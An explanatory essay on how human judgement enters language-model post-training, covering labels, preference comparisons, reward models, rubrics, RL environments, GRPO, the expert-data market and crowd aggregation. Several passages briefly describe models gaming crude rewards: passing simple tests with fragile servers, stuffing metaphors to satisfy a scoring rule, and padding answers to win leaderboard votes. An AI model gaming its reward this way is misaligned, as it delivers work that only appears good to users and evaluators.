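# Expert data and crowdsourced labels in the training of frontier language models

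## How human judgement enters the training of a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large corpus, mostly web pages. Post-training covers all later training and is meant to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. People supply much of the material for post-training. They write answers, compare answers, draft grading criteria and build practice tasks, often as contractors for companies that sell the results to AI developers. Developers of frontier models (the most capable language models of their time), the companies that sell them data, and academic researchers disagree about how expert these people need to be and how hard their tasks need to be.

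Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates the difference between pretraining and post-training with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Lambert thinks light post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but that this description fits less well at frontier labs, where post-training now takes far more computation.

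Surge AI, a company that sells training data, published *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional work. One of its questions is the kind a tax adviser gets. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether it would be better for tax to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna would qualify on either date. But she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, and sales can be delayed, so a competent adviser would mention that deadline without being asked. Human judgement about an answer to her question can reach a model in five forms.

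### Labels and demonstrations

The smallest human contribution to training is a label. For example, a worker reads a message and the question "Is this about selling a home?", then clicks yes or no. This takes seconds and produces one bit of information. A model trained on many such labels learns to sort messages into categories, but not how to reply to them.

Labels still have a place in building chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, with a method that became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Raters marked, yes or no, whether an answer made up facts, gave harmful advice or respected a constraint in the instruction. They could easily also mark whether an answer mentions the last date on which the sale qualifies, but it takes someone who knows the rule to think of adding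 that question.

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. For Anna, it would be the whole reply, telling her that both dates work, explaining the rule and warning her not to let the sale go past August 2027. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, recorded an average of about 15 minutes per demonstration. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where people summarised passages of books, estimated two and a half minutes of reading and four of writing.

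Training on demonstrations works the same way as pretraining. The model receives the question and the first part of the written answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the token the writer used more probable, and repeats this for each token in the answer. The model learns the answer's form, tone and content with no indication of which parts mattered most, and the training data includes no bad answers marked as bad. The model also learns the writer's omissions, such as a relevant date the writer forgot to mention.

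### Comparisons and the reward model

In a preference comparison, the model produces two answers and the rater chooses the better one, writing little or nothing. For example, if two replies to Anna both approve the two dates but only the second includes the deadline, a rater who knows the rule picks the second.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, annotators compared two answers and chose among seven options: three degrees of preference for the first answer, three for the second, and "neither is valid". They justified each choice in 10 to 50 words, and three to five people judged every pair independently. Lambert points out that developers commonly reduce finer scales to a plain win or loss before training, so these scales are often less informative than they sound.

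Raters can compare outputs faster than they can write them, but the need to read limits the time saved. *WebGPT* recorded about 10 minutes per comparison. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* put the time at a minute and a half plus reading, and noted that each comparison provides less than one bit of information, compared with potentially thousands for a demonstration.

Lambert's reason for collecting comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A rater can therefore recognise work better than her own, and the comparison also gives the model an example of what to avoid. But the winning answer only has to be better than the one beside it, so both may be wrong. A rater who has never heard of the two-in-five-years rule might well prefer the shorter reply to Anna, which leaves out the deadline.

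Raters cannot keep up with the number of answers a model produces during training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers in the raters' place. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which supposes that every answer *i* has a hidden score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

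The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer. With a gap of one point, the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, 88%.

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so the reward model has to infer them. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that yields a single number. It reads the prompt with each of the two answers, and the training program adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

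$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}\right)$$

If the reward model scores the rater's choice two points higher than the other answer, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes the model little. If it scores the choice two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. After training on enough pairs, the model's scores predict which answers raters would choose among those no rater has seen. To get more comparisons from each reading of a prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

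The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers like those that scored highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement and too much optimisation for its score will produce answers that score well but are not good.

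### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one particular task. A rubric for Anna's question might award five points for confirming that both dates qualify, five for giving the end of August 2027 as the approximate cut-off, and two for explaining the residence rule. It might deduct two for advising her, without any warning, to wait for a better market. A rater who compares two answers either doesn't record her reasons or writes them in a sentence that nobody uses for training. Whoever writes a rubric records the reasons once, and a language model can then apply them to thousands of answers.

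Lambert reproduces a template for science questions that gives a good idea of the format. It calls for 7 to 20 items, each a single checkable sentence. Things the answer should contain carry weights from 1 to 5, common mistakes carry −1 or −2, and every item must be clear enough that a non-expert could apply it without looking anything up. (The template is an instruction to a language model, which drafts the rubric from a reference answer. People are not the only possible authors.)

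Writing a rubric by hand almost certainly takes at least as long as working out the answer, since the writer has to work out the answer first and then imagine how others would get it wrong. The model being trained produces its own attempts and learns which of them met more of the criteria, without ever being shown an ideal reply.

### Tasks, environments and scored attempts

The largest thing a person can build for a model is a task for it to practise on. A reinforcement learning (RL) task consists of a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores an attempt. The model makes its attempt in an environment, which is a set of files, tools and simulated software. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research organisation Epoch AI. Their examples include a code repository with a failing test, where the grader reruns the tests, and a working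 imitation of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates.

In this form, Anna's question might reach the model as a folder instead of three sentences. The folder might hold her purchase contract, utility bills that show when she really moved out, and an email from a buyer who keeps postponing. Surge AI's tax assignments contain a median of 30 files, and one has 123. The files include tax returns, payroll records and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. Tax experts write the assignment, the supporting records, the expected outcome and the grading criteria, and each task goes through three layers of expert review. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. The best model on the leaderboard at publication, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. It built this collection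 as a test, but tasks built the same way can also be used for training. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, which suggests hours of skilled work or more.

Where the answer is a number or a piece of code, the grader can be an ordinary program that checks it against an answer key or a test. This gives a verifiable reward. Where the answer is advice, the grader is more likely to be a language model with a rubric. Either way the output is a score, and a widely used rule for learning from such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task. The grader gives each attempt a reward *r*, and the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

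$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in an attempt with a negative advantage. It also limits the size of each update.

Suppose the model tries Anna's question eight times, and the grader awards 1 for mentioning the August deadline and 0 for missing it. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The rarer a success is, the more strongly training reinforces it. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

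In Surge AI's test, OpenAI's Astra missed Anna's deadline in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus caught it in all five. If this had been a training task graded only on the deadline, neither model would have learned anything from its attempts. A task's pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore depends on which model is trying it, so the people who build tasks have to keep adjusting the difficulty as models change.

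GRPO caught on partly because it needs one less large model. The method it adapted, proximal policy optimization, normally uses a further model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, while GRPO uses the group's average. This requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 attempts for each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and raised a small model's accuracy on a benchmark of competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%. Its rewards came from a reward model, but the formula works the same way when a program checks the answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) writes the reward as a function of the attempt and the recorded answer. If the recorded answer is wrong, a correct attempt can receive a negative advantage.

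### Two variables that travel together

From the click to the environment, the tasks in these examples became more complex, and the people doing them became more qualified. Developers can vary task complexity and workers' qualifications separately, though people arguing about "expert data" tend to treat the two as one change.

Crowdworkers are recruited in large numbers for short paid tasks and need no subject qualifications. Expert annotators are chosen for a degree, licence or work experience in the subject. Crowdworkers are known for doing simple tasks. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), for example, describes online workers checking whether a photograph shows the intended object. But they also do complex tasks. For *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), online workers wrote full demonstrations for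 1,000 varied instructions after passing three screening questions, including how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". Experts also do simple tasks. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code, and had these experts choose among seven options and write a sentence or two of explanation.

| | Simple task: a click or a choice | Complex task: an answer, a rubric or an environment |
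|---|---|---|
| **Crowdworkers** | Confirming that a photo shows the named object (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*) | Writing answers to 1,000 instructions (*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*) |
| **Expert annotators** | Choosing the better of two answers about science or code (Wang and colleagues) | Building a tax assignment with its records and grading criteria (Surge AI) |

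The lines between the cells are blurry. *WebGPT* used contractors who usually had at least an undergraduate degree, but did not select them for their field of study. Complexity is also ambiguous, since it can refer to what the person produces or to what the model has to do. A software engineer who clicks on the better of two long programs produces a simple label, although writing such programs is a complex task.

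Still, the table helps in interpreting evidence. An experiment that compares expert-built environments with crowdsourced clicks changes both who does the work and how complex the task is. If the model trained on the environments is better, no one can tell whether the experts or the environments caused the improvement. Separating the two effects requires one comparison in which experts and crowdworkers do the same task, and another in which the same people do tasks of different complexity.

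### From image tags to simulated offices

The two variables became hard to separate because the industry changed both over roughly the same fifteen years. Large-scale annotation for machine learning took off with images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recounts how the creators of ImageNet took nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, searched Flickr for matching photographs, and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. The first release had about 5,000 categories with about 600 images each, and by autumn 2011 there were about 32,000 categories.

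The work was deliberately narrow and required no qualifications. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), ImageNet workers saw a proposed label with a definition and a Wikipedia link, and only confirmed or denied it. They never saw other labels that might have fitted better. Several workers voted on each image as a quality check. Workers on *LSUN* (2015), a later image collection, answered questions like "Is this a kitchen?", with the answer preset to "No". They began with 15 practice images and had to correct any mistake before continuing. The dataset kept only labels that two people had confirmed.

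Preference comparisons also started out simple. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a reward. The model included a fixed chance of human error, however obvious the right choice was.

Text required more work from people. *WebGPT* first hired freelancers through the hiring site Upwork, then used Surge AI to find more. It ended with 56 contractors, and the top five provided about half the data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, but did not require professional knowledge. These contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about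 33,000, and a further 31,000 prompts needed no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. This is a large improvement to get from about 40 non-specialists, though it helped that nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing and few resembled Anna's.

Specialists joined the annotators over the next three years. Wang and colleagues sort the public preference datasets into generations. The first used crowdworkers and volunteers with limited checks. The second used either GPT-4 in place of the human rater or people with better training. The third collected several judgements per pair and removed outliers. Their own dataset added specialists, who were part of a workforce of over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions.

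Meanwhile, demand for ordinary written answers fell. Lambert judges that stronger models have largely replaced people as writers of demonstrations, except on some of the hardest problems. Verifiable rewards spread after Tülu 3 in late 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 model soon afterwards, which created demand for environments in which models could practise. Barber and Denain report that by 2026 some startups built only environments, AI labs had in-house teams building them, and the old labelling companies had started selling them too. Coding and office work drew the most interest. Surge AI, which found 46 of *WebGPT*'s 56 contractors in 2021, now has a tax attorney with over ten years at firms such as PwC and Deloitte among the experts behind assignments like Anna's.

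## The case for data made by experts

The people who argue hardest for expert data mostly sell it. Edwin Chen founded and runs Surge AI, the company behind Anna's question and the tax assignments. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers and software engineers to build tasks and grading criteria for AI labs. Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, where engineers build RL environments "to sell to the leading AI labs", according to its job advert *Junior Software Engineer*. All of them earn more if labs believe them, so their numbers are worth checking. Their reasons are still worth hearing, because they have watched labs buy this data more closely than almost anyone outside a lab.

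*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argues that early chatbots only had to learn the basics, which people paid a few dollars an hour could teach through narrow, repetitive tasks. Models have now mastered the basics, but they struggle with long jobs such as managing a large software project. For example, a model rewarded for passing simple tests can learn to build a server system that works in the test but goes down as soon as one machine fails. An infrastructure engineer who has run such systems knows to check for that. Besiroglu and colleagues think this kind of tacit knowledge is now the bottleneck to progress. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) argues more broadly that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated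 a model.

The advocates don't agree on who the experts should be. Besiroglu and colleagues want full-time specialists who spend months on the work, and they rule out both low-paid crowds and skilled contractors who work sporadically. Mercor supplies contractors, and Foody puts its network at more than five million experts. Mechanize itself advertises for engineers with zero to two years of experience, including people about to graduate. The term "expert" can therefore mean a senior lawyer or a new graduate who can write Python. Within weeks of the claim that low-paid data work is ending, *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025) disputed it in TIME.

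### Telling a right answer from a plausible one

Raters can often recognise a better answer than they could write, but advocates of expert data think this stops being true when the rater knows too little about the subject. For example, a rater who doesn't know the relevant tax rule has to judge answers to a tax question by how they look.

In Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), Chen contrasts Surge's own annotators with visitors to LM Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can vote for the better of two answers. He says Arena visitors skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks flashiest, so the easiest way to climb the leaderboard is to add bold type, double the emojis and triple the length, even if the model starts making things up. He says Surge's annotators check the code and the physics equations before they judge. Chen says Surge has seen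 the leaderboard effect in its own data, but he gives no figures. The two groups also differ in more than knowledge, since Surge pays its annotators and monitors their work, while Arena visitors vote in passing. An amateur who spends half an hour checking an answer with a search engine might do much better than a physicist who skims it.

Chen gave an older example to Diebold in *5 Q’s for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*. Surge had trained a model on GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and the model performed badly. Surge's team then reread 1,000 random comments and judged 30% of the labels wrong. The dataset labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, and a comment about aggressively telling a friend "I love them" as anger. Chen blamed raters who misunderstood English slang and took any swearing as a sign of a bad mood. The 30% depends on the Surge team's own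 judgment, but the labels in these examples are hard to defend. They show that competence matters even for the simplest labels, though it needn't come with a degree, since these raters lacked familiarity with how people joke online.

Foody extends the argument to models that judge other models. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk, he says a model that makes a poor slide deck has trouble finding its own mistakes, like a student marking his own homework. If Anthropic wanted to improve its Fable model, he says, Fable might get half the grading criteria right and half wrong, which is too noisy to train on. He thinks that in most fields a person has to measure what lies beyond the model's ability.

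He allows several exceptions. In mathematics and some coding, a program can check the result. In cybersecurity, one agent can attack while another defends. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one has written. These exceptions are broad, because labs first used this kind of training in mathematics and coding, and Barber and Denain quote a researcher who says tasks are most plentiful in those two fields. The argument is strongest for advice, reports and other work with no answer key, such as a reply to Anna.

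The argument also has a time limit. If a rater has to be at least as capable as the model, a model that surpasses the tax attorney needs a different judge. Chen replied on Lenny's Podcast that people will have something to teach until AI reaches general human ability, almost by definition, and in December 2025 he thought that was a decade or more away. In June 2026 he told Every (2026) that he could see AI becoming capable of winning a Fields Medal or a Nobel Prize within five years.

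### What a checklist leaves out

Suppose a lab wants a model to write an eight-line poem about the moon. A rater could check that the output is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon". Chen objects that a dull poem can pass all three checks. He wants raters to notice whether the imagery is subtle, whether the poem surprises them, and whether they learn something about moonlight from it. There are many ways to write a good poem, so two people with excellent taste may prefer different ones. For this reason, he distrusts agreement between raters as a measure of quality in poetry and in mathematics, a view he explained on a podcast from the software company Weights & Biases.

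Training on crude measures can make a model's writing worse. When Surge tested models on creative writing, some of them put a metaphor in every sentence. Chen told Every that he suspects a scoring rule gave a point for literary imagery, and the models learned to produce more of it. He also blames leaderboard voters for rewarding flashy metaphors. His explanation is a plausible guess about other companies' training.

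Surge's alternative is to collect thousands of signals about each worker. The company records keystrokes and speed, has people review the work, and trains models on what a worker produces to see whether the models improve. Chen compares this to a search engine, which has to remove spam and then separately find the best page. A worker selected this way might be a published poet or someone with no qualifications who writes well. The poem is therefore evidence for choosing people by ability, but it provides little evidence about whether they need credentials.

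This view is in some tension with what Surge sells, which includes rubrics. Anna's deadline is a simple item to check, but someone had to know the rule to put it on the list. Foody makes this case for rubrics, arguing that whoever writes one for a slide deck has to foresee the ten or so different decks that would all be good and the dozens of mistakes that would spoil one. An expert's list may well capture most of what matters in tax advice, but Chen doesn't think any list could do the same for the poem.

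### Why a cheap task might waste compute

The most quantitative argument comes from Mechanize. In August 2025 Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a lab spends on computation when it trains a model on one RL task. They started from the price of xAI's Grok 4, which was $15 per million tokens of output. They then needed the length of an attempt. A typical attempt at a problem from SWE-bench Verified, an older test of bug fixing, took about 20,000 tokens, and in their experience the newest training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found lengths growing fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens a year later. Finally, they assumed that the model makes 64 attempts at each task:

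$$0.5\ \text{million tokens} \times 15\ \text{dollars per million} \times 64\ \text{attempts} = 480\ \text{dollars}$$

That is the cost of using the task in one training run. Labs reuse tasks across research and production runs, and Erdil and colleagues assumed five uses, for a total of $2,400. (With the 100,000-token attempts of 2025, the same sum gives $96 a run and $480 over five uses, which matches their advice at the time not to spend much less than $500 on a task.)

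They describe data and compute as complements, so spending heavily on one is mostly wasted without the other. They compare buying a $100 task and then spending $2,400 to train on it to fitting cheap tyres to a Ferrari. With the same spending on compute, the total is $2,500 for the $100 task and $3,400 for a $1,000 task. The expensive task is therefore the better buy if the model learns more than 1.36 times as much from it. If compute were free, the model would have to learn more than ten times as much.

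So nearly everything depends on the $2,400, and there are good reasons to think it is too high. It is based on an API price, which is what customers pay, not what the computation costs the lab. Erdil and colleagues defend this as an opportunity cost, because the lab could have sold the same capacity. That holds if customers are waiting for it. A lab with spare capacity gives up only the cost of running its chips, which should be well below the selling price if the business is profitable.

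The number of uses is also doubtful. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion, Erdil says that a typical training run uses a task "maybe a couple of times", because a model that sees the same tasks too often doesn't generalise well. The compute used on any single task is therefore "kind of small". His colleague Stephen Yang adds that labs need so many RL tasks that they buy cheaper ones in very large quantities. They pay more per task for evaluations, the tests they use to compare versions of a model. A lab may run a trusted evaluation on hundreds of versions, with dozens of attempts at each task, so the compute per task adds up. Erdil repeats the comparison with tyres, but with the evaluation as the expensive car. Five uses across all of a lab's runs is compatible with a couple of uses in each, but $2,400 per task does not seem small.

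Foody said in his Sequoia Capital talk that Mercor trained the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 of its tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $278 per task. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, put the cost for a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. The table repeats the comparison between a $100 task and a $1,000 task for these two estimates, on the assumption that a lab can buy as many tasks as it likes at either price and that what the model learns from them adds up.

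| Basis of the estimate | Compute per task | How much more the $1,000 task must teach |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, five uses | $2,400 | 1.4 times as much |
| The same cost per run, two uses | $960 | 1.8 times as much |
| Mercor's run, from the Sequoia Capital talk | $278 | 3.4 times as much |
| Greenblatt's low estimate, from Redwood Research | $10 | 9.2 times as much |

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Unless compute is nearly free, a lab should pay something extra for a better task, and it should pay more as attempts get longer. How much extra depends on how much more a model learns from an expensive task, which none of these estimates measures.

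Erdil and colleagues also predicted that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task and moving away from tasks made cheaply by crowds of contractors or generated by programs. Barber and Denain report a usual range of $200 to $2,000, which is below that price. One founder they interviewed called $20,000 possible but rare, and such prices occur for especially complex software tasks. Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as his example for legal work. Ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour comes to $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. Labs therefore pay far more than $100 for many tasks, but a few thousand dollars looks like the upper part of the market rather than the norm. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's $2,400 figure, so their article isn't independent support for it.

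The simulated software costs extra. Barber and Denain report about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, although one replica can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost. Two founders independently said that a lab pays four to five times as much if the seller agrees not to sell the same work to anyone else, so a high price can reflect exclusivity as much as skill.

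### What the labs are buying

The companies with the best models should find it easiest to replace experts with those models, but they still pay for experts. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. Revenue grew this fast even though Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of a security breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November Foody announced a further $750 million of investment at a valuation of $20 billion. Chen says Surge took in more than $1 billion in a year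 with fewer than 100 employees.

Labs can see how their models change after training on expert data, so the fact that they keep buying more is evidence that it helps. Chen goes further and says that data was a big part of why Claude led in coding and writing for so long, along with Anthropic's taste in deciding what to aim for. He is well placed to know, but as a data supplier he would probably think so whether or not it was true.

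Sacra's *Mercor*, an analyst's profile, estimates that 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes directly to contractors. Gross revenue is the right measure of customer spending, but it greatly overstates what Mercor keeps. It also combines sales of training data with sales of evaluations. Labs were already spending heavily on human data before they turned to experts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, at over $1.4 billion. Meta has since absorbed most of Scale, so some of Mercor's growth may come from labs that needed a new supplier.

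Foody says in his talk that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such lab would spend $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all customers in the first half of 2026. Either few labs buy on that scale or, more likely, most tasks in these orders cost far less than $2,000. Lower prices would fit Yang's remark that labs buy RL tasks cheaply and in bulk.

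Expert data is also cheap compared with the rest of a lab's budget. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. If the ratio is anything like that, a lab could buy experts' work without strong proof that it is worth the money, either as insurance or because its rivals buy it.

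The purchases can't show how the same model would have turned out with cheaper data, and neither can Mercor's run on GLM 4.7. Training on 1,800 tasks raised the model's score on corporate law tasks from 4.7% to 26.6%, a large gain that Foody says carried over to other tests of professional work. But he describes no second run on cheaper tasks with the same compute. Experiments of that kind would be better evidence than any sales figure. The sellers have published a few results on what models learn from their environments, including Surge's CoreCraft experiment.

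Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, came closest to publicly replacing generalists with specialists. On 12 September 2025 it laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which cites Business Insider. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes the email to workers: "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including science, finance and medicine.

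xAI was still seeking specialists in March, when it advertised for traders, portfolio managers and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). In June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) cited people with knowledge of the matter who said that xAI had paused hiring of professionals to train Grok. The pause doesn't show that xAI returned to generalists, since companies stop hiring for many reasons, but anyone who cites the layoffs as proof that specialists work better should mention the pause too. xAI released no results with either decision.

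### Whether better environments would bring a sudden jump

Greenblatt agrees that the quality of expert environments matters, but he rejects the stronger claim that models will leap ahead once labs have enough good ones. People who make this claim say labs have so far trained on poor environments because good ones were hard to get quickly. Greenblatt expects that better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements help keep progress on its existing trend, and without them it would slow down. The trend is made up of advances that each feel like a breakthrough inside a company.

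One reply is that labs have only recently started to take environment quality seriously, so most of the gain is still to come. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort would probably come from other work that was nearly as useful. He concedes that progress would be faster than the trend if environments turned out to be a far better use of money than the alternatives, but he saw no public evidence of this when he wrote in 2025.

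Another reply is that models will soon build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expects this help to arrive gradually, because a model that can't yet build a good environment alone can already help a person build a mediocre one. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to create a high-quality new class of environment, and that in about three years models might be able to do this mostly on their own. He describes these estimates as loose. He also allows for a surprise, since he counts perhaps two AI breakthroughs in twenty years that clearly broke the trend.

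None of this gives labs a reason to buy cheap tasks. Greenblatt thinks labs can reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the compute for training on it, to within a factor of ten. He points out that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and that builders can often make many similar environments at once, which justifies a lot of skilled labour on each batch. But he suspects that most of the improvement may come from learning to build better environments for the same money, in which case models should learn more from a $1,000 task bought in 2027 than from one bought in 2025.

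## The case for many ordinary raters

A lab that wants to know which of two replies is better could ask five ordinary people instead of an expert and go with the majority. One argument for this is that mistakes people make independently tend to cancel out, so a group can be more accurate than any of its members. Another is that on questions of value, such as whether a joke is offensive, ordinary people may deserve to be asked regardless of how accurate they are.

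### How mistakes cancel

Take a question with two possible answers and five raters who each get such questions right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are. All five are right 16.8% of the time, exactly four are right 36.0% of the time, and exactly three 30.9%, which adds up to about 84%. For an odd number of raters *n*, each with accuracy *p*, the formula is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

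The majority vote of five people who are each right 70% of the time is about as accurate as one expert who is right 84% of the time. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is less accurate than a single rater, and adding more raters lowers its accuracy further.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
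|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |

This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, and it favors adding raters only if each one is right more than half the time. Most people can probably tell whether a reply to Anna is rude. But if most would overlook the value of mentioning her deadline, asking a hundred people can make the wrong choice nearly certain. The formula also assumes that raters err independently, which is false when they share a misconception.

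### Working out whom to trust

A plain majority gives a careful rater and a careless one the same vote. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, without an answer key. For comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, it works like this:

1. Estimate the true label of every comment, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those estimates as correct, and count how often each rater called a toxic comment toxic and a harmless one harmless.
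3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to raters who made fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and step 2 estimates one rater's accuracy at 90% and four others' at 60%. The accurate rater labels a comment toxic and the other four label it harmless. Her vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for toxic. Each of the other votes gives odds of 1.5 to 1 for harmless, and together the four multiply to about 5 to 1. The combined odds are roughly 9 to 5 for toxic, or 64%, so the estimated label is toxic even though most of the raters chose harmless. A rater who is right half the time has no influence, and a vote from one who is right less often counts as evidence against the label she picks.

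It also helps to count wrong "toxic" labels separately from wrong "harmless" labels. If someone marks every comment with a swear word as toxic, her "harmless" labels are still good evidence, even though her "toxic" labels mean little. But the method assesses raters only by comparing them with one another, so it could mark down the one person who knew something relevant that the others didn't.

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested how many ordinary raters it takes to replace an expert. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, with ten workers on each item. All 21,690 labels cost $25.82. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions. The researchers averaged several workers' ratings and measured how closely the averages followed the experts' ratings.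 On average, it took four non-experts to match one expert. Anger, disgust and sadness each took two, joy took seven, surprise took nine, and for fear ten were not quite enough.

On another task, workers read a paragraph containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of the United States or the head of another country. The crowd's vote differed from the expert label on one of 177 examples. In that example, the expert label was wrong, since it classed the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine out of ten workers disagreed with it. The crowd did slightly less well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 90%, while experts had agreed with each other 91% and 96% of the time on different parts of the data.

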